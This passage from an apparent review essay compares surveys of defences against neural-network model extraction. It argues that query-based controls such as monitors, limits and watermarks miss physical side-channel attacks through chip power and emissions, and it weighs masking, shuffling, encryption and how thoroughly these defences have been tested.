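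The rarity of physical attacks outside the laboratory is a good reason to give them fewer pages than query attacks, but not to leave out the conditions under which they work. In a few hundred words, a survey could describe the main results on current chips, what each attacker needed, and how much of the network remained unknown. That would help device makers more than a longer list of citations, without overstating how common the attacks are.

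### What evidence would settle it

A confirmed theft by physical attack would be the clearest evidence that such attacks deserve more attention. To confirm one, investigators would need evidence of the method, such as seized recordings, a witness or the attacker's own notes. Finding the same weights in a competitor's product would not be enough, because an employee might have leaked them or a thief might have copied the file.

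Experiments could also answer much of the question. In the most useful one, attackers would try to extract a complete, reasonably modern network from a commercial device running its normal software, after preparing on a different device and without special signals to mark the calculations. They would report the copy's fidelity, the number of recordings and the total cost, and compare these with the best query-based attack on the same model. A cheap and faithful copy would make the present coverage look far too small. If several well-funded teams could not get past the first few layers, the coverage would look more reasonable, at least for model theft.

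Measuring the risk to conversations requires a different test. Researchers would need to record a device's power or electromagnetic signals while people used it for ordinary purposes, with prompts and answers new to the recognition system, and report how much private information they recovered. An attacker could recover this information without copying the model, so failure to extract a full set of weights would be weak evidence that conversations are safe.

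## What the classifications mean for defences

A survey's categories shape the defences it recommends. A survey that treats extraction mainly as something done through queries will mostly recommend ways to control queries. The maker of a camera or a medical scanner could follow all of that advice and still leave the model open to extraction through the chip's power use and emissions.

### Defences built around queries

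Oliynyk and colleagues sort defences by whether they detect a theft or try to prevent it. Detection tells the owner that someone is copying the model or has already done so. Prevention usually aims to make the copy too poor to be useful. The two groups contain nine methods:

| Goal | Method | How it works | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Unique model identifiers | The owner checks a suspect model for a property that copies inherit | 2 |
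| Detection | Watermarking | The owner plants hidden behaviour that reveals a copy | 4 |
| Detection | Monitoring | Software looks for suspicious patterns in the queries | 9 |
| Prevention | Basic restrictions | The service returns less detail, such as only the likeliest label | 2 |
| Prevention | Training from scratch | The owner avoids building on a public model that attackers may also have | 2 |
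| Prevention | Differential privacy | The service blurs answers near the boundary between labels | 2 |
| Prevention | Altered inputs | The service slightly changes what the model receives | 4 |
| Prevention | Altered outputs | The service returns slightly inexact or misleading answers | 10 |
| Prevention | Model modification | The owner changes the design or parameters but largely keeps the behaviour | 4 |

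(Some papers appear in two rows.)

None of the nine methods is specific to side channels. Oliynyk and colleagues acknowledge this "rather large gap", but only in their conclusion. They report that model owners mainly rely on ordinary security, such as strictly controlling access to hardware and software or keeping sensitive models on separate machines. That may work in a data centre, but a manufacturer can't control who handles a device after selling it.

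The survey also recommends defences according to what the owner wants to protect. For an architecture, it recommends modifying the model to disguise the original design. Side-channel attacks usually target architectures, but the survey compares defences only against query-based attacks. Even for those attacks, there is little evidence on model modification. One group claimed, without an experiment, that its method would hinder direct recovery of the weights, and another speculated that a different method would fail.

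Zhao and colleagues sort defences into four groups, which are attack detection, ownership verification, attack prevention and integrated defences. Separating ownership verification from detection is sensible, since proving that a model is stolen is a different task from noticing a theft in progress. But no group is devoted to side channels. They describe some integrated defences as comprehensive, although most of these combine several ways of obstructing queries. TransLinkGuard is an exception because it puts an authorisation step in secure hardware on the device.

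The defences against leakage appear later, in one paragraph about edge devices, so a manufacturer who looks up edge computing will find them, but a reader who relies on the four groups will miss them.

The four groups do include one side-channel defence, NeurObfuscator, which disguises the number and size of a network's layers. Zhao and colleagues list it as a form of model modification, whereas *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a defence against side channels. Counting only the methods labelled "side channel" would therefore slightly understate what Zhao and colleagues cover.

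### Why API controls miss a probe

Zhao and colleagues' formulas for query defences show what these defences can respond to. Here M is the model and Q is the set of queries a user has sent.

- A monitor raises an alarm if f(Q, M) > τ, where f measures how suspicious the queries and answers look and τ is a threshold.
- A query limit allows answers while |Q| ≤ B, where |Q| is the number of queries and B is the limit.
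- A service that alters its outputs returns M(x) + ε(x) instead of M(x), where ε(x) is a small change to the answer for input x.

None of these formulas has a term for power or emissions. A probe beside the chip adds nothing to Q, so it can't trigger the monitor or use up the limit. Altering the output doesn't help either, because the chip calculates M(x) before the service adds ε(x). In the October 2026 study of membership inference from power measurements, the attacker did better than guessing without seeing the model's answers.

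Mohammadi and colleagues describe passive attacks as typically stealthy, whereas active ones, such as fault injection, often leave detectable traces. A survey that puts both under "hardware side channels" can therefore mislead readers about how likely a defender is to notice an attack.

Suppose a clinic uses a handheld scanner with a built-in model that labels skin lesions. The manufacturer protects the model only through its API. The scanner accepts up to 1,000 images a day, checks them for suspicious patterns and shows only the most likely label. A nurse scans 40 patients in one day while someone else in the room records the scanner's emissions.

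| Control | What it checks or changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query limit | 40 images, against a limit of 1,000 | The scanner answers every query |
| Monitor | Whether the images look suspicious | No alarm, because they are ordinary patients' scans |
| Label only | How much of the answer the nurse sees | The chip still calculates the full answer |

All three controls work as intended, and the scanner's query log would look the same if no one had recorded anything.

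The limit of 1,000 queries a day could still slow some physical attacks. If each of the roughly 15 million recordings in the BarraCUDA attack had required a separate query, collecting them would have taken about 41 years. The limit would do much less against attacks that need only a few recordings, as some attacks on architectures and users' inputs do. A monitor might also notice the queries if an attack required unusual inputs, but it would not detect the measurement itself.

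### Proving ownership afterwards

A watermark may help a model's owner prove a theft later, but it does not stop or detect a side-channel measurement. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, that is evidence that it is a copy. A thief who recovers the weights exactly, whether from queries or from a chip's emissions, also copies this behaviour.

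This follows from how such watermarks work, but Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison includes no test on a model stolen through a side channel. Small errors in the recovered weights might weaken the watermark, and the watermark would be missing if the thief took only the architecture and trained new weights.

The method of Jia and colleagues trains a watermark into the model itself. DAWN instead changes the service's answers to a small number of queries, so that anyone who trains a copy on those answers also copies the watermark. A device maker worried about physical attacks would need a watermark in the model itself, since DAWN's is not in the weights on the chip.

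Dataset inference, one of the methods that need no watermark, tests whether a suspect model behaves as if it was trained on the owner's data. Oliynyk and colleagues report that it can misidentify a model as stolen if that model was trained on similar data. They also note that watermarks and identifiers are useless if the thief never makes the copy public. Neither helps a patient whose scan someone has reconstructed from the scanner's emissions.

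### Hiding the signal

Defences against physical side channels try to remove the leakage or break its connection with the secret. Sanjaya and colleagues sort them by where the designer adds them. Masking changes the algorithm, dual-rail encoding changes the chip's logic, and noise injection changes the circuit. Horváth and colleagues also describe constant-time code and shielding. Shuffling and desynchronisation make it harder to compare recordings.

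| Defence | What it hides | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | The link between secret data and running time | Quick cases have to take as long as slow ones |
| Masking | The link between the real data and power use | Extra calculations and random numbers |
| Dual-rail logic | Differences in switching between one value and another | Extra circuitry |
| Shuffling | Which operation happens at which moment | Generating and following a random order |
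| Desynchronisation | The exact moment of each operation | Random delays |
| Shielding | Electromagnetic emissions outside the device | Materials and space |

No single defence in the table covers every signal. Constant-time code can still use different amounts of power for different data, and shielding a device does not change the power it draws. An ordinary product's casing may not shield it much. *Kraken* reports picking up a graphics card's emissions through a sheet of glass.

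Masking splits a value into random parts. Suppose a network has to multiply an input of 5 by a weight of 3. The chip picks a random number, say 2, and splits the input into 2 and 3. It multiplies each part by the weight to get 6 and 9, which add up to 15. It never handles the 5 directly, and it keeps the 6 and the 9 separate as long as it can. It splits the input differently each time, so its power use no longer follows the real values in a simple way.

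In this example, masking doubles the number of multiplications. Activation functions add more computation because they can't always be applied to each part separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU of 3 is 3, but if 3 is split into 5 and −2, applying ReLU to each part gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5. A masked network therefore needs a more complicated way to calculate this step.

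Shuffling changes the order in which a chip processes values without changing the values themselves. If a chip processes nine weights in a random order each time, a given weight appears at a given moment in only about one recording in nine. An attacker who studies that one moment therefore gets an average signal nine times weaker. Averaging reduces random noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of recordings, so the attacker would need roughly 9<sup>2</sup>, or 81, times as many. This is a simplified estimate, not a measured result for a neural network. Desynchronisation works on a similar principle, using random delays to misalign the recordings. Mohammadi and colleagues note that statistical attacks on weights need finely synchronised recordings.

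The surveys do not use the term "masking" consistently. Horváth and colleagues use "masking" for making power use depend on masked data instead of the actual data. Zhao and colleagues use "side-channel masking" for any technique that obscures the signal, including balancing the power, adding noise and randomising the computation. A product described as having side-channel masking could therefore have any of several protections.

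Zhao and colleagues also list secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate a program from other software. The attack on an enclave in Sanjaya and colleagues' survey showed that isolation alone does not hide the chip's power use. Zhao and colleagues also describe building a secret key into the hardware. They consider it very hard to extract the correct parameters "without physical access to the device", but many side-channel attackers have that access.

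Horváth and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues introduce these defences without reporting how much each one slows a device or how much chip area it needs. Those figures matter more for neural networks than for many other programs, because a network may repeat the same operation millions of times for each answer. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that many edge devices have limited processing power and that manufacturers must keep them cheap. Without the figures, a manufacturer can't tell whether masking would make a scanner slightly slower or too slow to use.

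### Models on phones and other devices

Nayan and colleagues organise both attacks and defences by where the attacker gets the model:

| Category | What the attacker can reach | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|
| App-based | The model file inside an app | Encryption or obfuscation |
| Device-based | The device's memory while the model runs | Secure hardware |
| Communication-based | Data or leakage from the hardware, including power and emissions | Randomisation or disguising the network |
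| Model-based | The model's answers to queries | Altered answers or monitoring |

This arrangement makes gaps easy to find, because each kind of attack has a matching kind of defence. Nayan and colleagues give the example of an Android app that diagnoses skin cancer and other conditions. Its developer needs a different protection for each of the four categories of attack.

One study measured how often developers encrypt their model files, which is the simplest protection. It examined about 210,000 Android apps released since 2020 and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were unique. Of the unique models, 33.8% could be extracted as ordinary unprotected files, as could 48.8% of all copies. For the developers of these models, encrypting the file is more urgent than masking the chip's power use.

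Encryption is also fast. On a Pixel 6 phone, encrypting a one-megabyte model took 0.05 seconds and decrypting it took 0.02. Nayan and colleagues also compared encryption's energy use with that of two defences against query attacks. Prediction Poisoning alters the model's answers to mislead anyone who trains a copy on them, while Adaptive Misinformation gives wrong answers to inputs unlike the data the model is meant for.

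| Defence | Network | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | ResNet-18 | 0.41 joules | 3.28 joules |
| Adaptive Misinformation | LeNet | 0.77 joules | 29.24 joules |
| Prediction Poisoning | LeNet | 0.42 joules | 33.47 joules |

The figures are only a rough guide because the networks differ, the two starting values for LeNet are far apart, and the researchers used an Intel measuring tool instead of testing a typical small device. Still, the figures suggest that defences against queries could drain a battery much faster than encryption would.

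The communication-based category has the largest gap between research and practice. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks but only eight defences, and they know of no industry defence. They list only one of the eight, NNReArch, as hiding electromagnetic emissions. It changes how the hardware schedules its calculations, and it protects the model's architecture but not its weights.

Nayan and colleagues could reproduce only three of these eight defences, but all seven that they list for the app-based category. They gave two graduate students up to a week to get each project's published code working. Some projects had no public code, and others depended on old software or unavailable hardware.

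Even the defences that worked were hard to use. ShadowNet divides a network between secure hardware and a graphics processor, and disguises the weights it sends to the graphics processor. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its results on three networks from the original paper, but preparing a model took five manual steps, and the researchers could not test the models they had collected from real apps.

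The broad category also weakens one of their conclusions. They doubt that communication-based attacks are practical because the attacker must run a program alongside the model or share its memory, which increases the risk of discovery. This objection is reasonable for cache attacks, but an electromagnetic probe requires neither. A manufacturer who applied the conclusion to the whole category would underestimate its stealthiest attacks.

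### Which defences researchers have tested

Most of the evidence on defences concerns query-based attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues compare 12 detection and 15 prevention methods with published attacks, all query-based. Several attacks succeeded even when the model returned only labels. Some early monitors failed against newer attacks, but no one had broken the later ones by the time of the survey. Oliynyk and colleagues caution that many combinations of attack and defence remain untested and that results may favour whichever side ran the experiment.

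Nayan and colleagues tested two defences, Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation, against the Knockoff Nets attack. Prediction Poisoning reduced the copy's accuracy more, while Adaptive Misinformation needed less computation. Both reduced the original model's accuracy by less than 1%. Knockoff Nets uses only queries, so these results don't show how well either defence works against side-channel attacks.

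Research on defences against query attacks has continued since then. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 survey includes MISLEADER, which trains a group of models to remain useful to customers while being harder to copy. Several of the side-channel defences that Nayan and colleagues describe are instead designed to hide a model's architecture. NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS disguise the network's structure, and an earlier method shuffles memory accesses and adds dummy ones.

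In 2024, Nayan and colleagues also anticipated a problem with networks that can stop early when they are confident of an answer. They recommended research into randomising the stopping point, though they expected some loss of speed or accuracy. GATEBLEED exploited early stopping a year later, which makes their recommendation more pressing.

The main review provides little evidence about defences against attacks on weights through power or emissions, because Horváth and colleagues assume in their threat model that the device has none. The successful attacks they describe therefore don't show that an attacker could defeat masking, or that masking would protect a full-sized network. A useful test would be to attack the same network with and without the defence, and report how many recordings each attack needed, how much of the network it recovered, and how much the defence slowed the network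 and added to the chip area.
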